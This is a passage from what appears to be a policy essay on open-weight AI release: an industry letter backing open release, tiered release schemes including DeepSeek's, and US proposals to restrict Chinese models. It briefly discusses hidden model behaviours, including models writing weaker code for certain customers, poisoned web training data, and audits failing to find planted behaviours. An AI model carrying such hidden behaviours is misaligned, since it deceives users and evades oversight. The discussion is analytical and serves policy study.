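More than 200 companies, including NVIDIA, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed a July 2026 letter organised by Microsoft to keep open release the default. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August.

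The letter's best argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so people who protect hospitals and power stations need models of similar ability that they can adapt and run themselves. If only a few companies control such models, one break-in or failure could affect everyone who depends on them. The signatories accept that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they think restrictions would weaken competition and drive innovation overseas.

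Some signatories have a financial interest in open-weight models. Shepard (2026) points out that these models could increase sales of chips from companies such as NVIDIA. But CrowdStrike and Cohere also signed, and both have published worrying findings about Chinese open-weight models. A company can distrust particular models and still oppose restrictions on open weights in general.

The letter's argument is weaker where it compares open weights to open-source software. A programmer can read source code and find the faulty line, but in AuditBench access to the weights often didn't help investigators find a hidden behaviour. Open weights also may not always help defenders as much as attackers. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and did not sign the letter, worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defence would take years.

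US policy has partly followed the signatories' view. The government's voluntary safety review of new frontier models exempts American open-weight models, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026).

### Release according to assessed risk

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose stricter release conditions for riskier models. Anyone could still download most models. If a powerful model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download the weights, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Other researchers could work with the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights. They say some future models might be too dangerous to release at all.

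Özcan and colleagues argue that safety tests have to come before a release because nobody can undo it. Each developer sets its own standard, and one company's caution achieves little if another releases something similar. They give the example of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic kept closed and flagged as possibly able to help people make biological and other weapons. In July 2025, DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that general benchmarks are a poor measure of danger, but the example shows why they want shared standards.

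Anthropic wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in July 2026 that he had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

DeepSeek adopted its own version of tiered release in December 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control:

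- A model less capable than the strongest existing open-weight model in that area can go out after the usual safety tests.
- A model that matches or exceeds it needs further analysis, safeguards and approval.
- A model that reaches the level of the leading closed models stays unreleased unless DeepSeek has documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin.

DeepSeek also tests models without its hosted filters before it releases their weights. This is sensible, but DeepSeek judges its own models. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that an internal ethics committee approves releases in the upper two tiers and invites outside experts only when it thinks they are needed. The tiers also have the usual problem with marginal risk, since each stronger release by any company raises the level that counts as ordinary.

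Tiered release would mainly protect third parties. A model that writes slightly weaker code for certain customers doesn't clearly fall into any of DeepSeek's four areas, so it might pass every test. If only approved researchers could download the model, fewer people would also be able to discover hidden behaviours. Independent testing before release could make up for this, but only if testers looked for such behaviours as well as dangerous abilities.

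### Restrictions by country of origin

The main advocates of restricting models by country of origin are members of the US Congress. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report by their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure and, with a narrow waiver, out of federal systems and contract work.

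Senators Rick Scott, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, sponsored a narrower bill for federal agencies in 2025. Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) explains that the bill would cover AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about this equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Models could be harder to remove because people copy them, rename them and build them into other products.

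The chairmen also argue that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. If tests can't show whether a model is safe, it is reasonable to ask who made it and whether a hostile government could give its maker orders. For a defence agency, even a small chance of sabotage may outweigh the savings from a cheaper model. A restriction on federal use also leaves private companies free to choose.

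A general ban would be harder to justify and to enforce. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls on published weights work only at the right chokepoints. A government can inspect a contractor or a large host much more easily than a file on somebody's laptop. Even the chairmen accept that running Chinese models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

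The US had not banned Chinese open-weight models as of October 2026, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In November, the Trump administration was considering a milder measure that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026).

### Does origin predict hidden behaviour?

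Origin is a good predictor of political censorship, which testers found mostly in Chinese models.

The evidence is much weaker for insecure code. Testers found that Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code for some customers, but Booz Allen found no change in Kimi K2.5's code when the prompt mentioned a US federal agency. Claude, the one American model in that test, wrote more secure code for the agency, so its code security may also depend on the customer. Testers would have to run the same tasks on many American and European models, with customers those models might treat differently, to find out whether Chinese models are unusual.

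A model's country of origin is a poor guide to behaviours that come from shared sources or ordinary training mistakes. Developers everywhere train on the public web, where anyone can plant poisoned pages. Llama 3.1 70B, an American model, had memorised far more of *The Alchemist* than the Chinese models of similar size. No one has shown a deliberate backdoor in a major developer's open-weight release, so there are no known cases from which to estimate whether one country's models are more likely to have one.

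A model's country of origin can also be hard to define. In a September 2026 advisory, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuse six Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models, including Claude and GPT. If this is true, some traits of Chinese models may come from American models. Composer 2 is an American product built on Chinese weights. The chairmen's proposal for an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models behind a product, would help buyers in such cases. It would be more useful if it also named the models, from any country, whose outputs were used in training.
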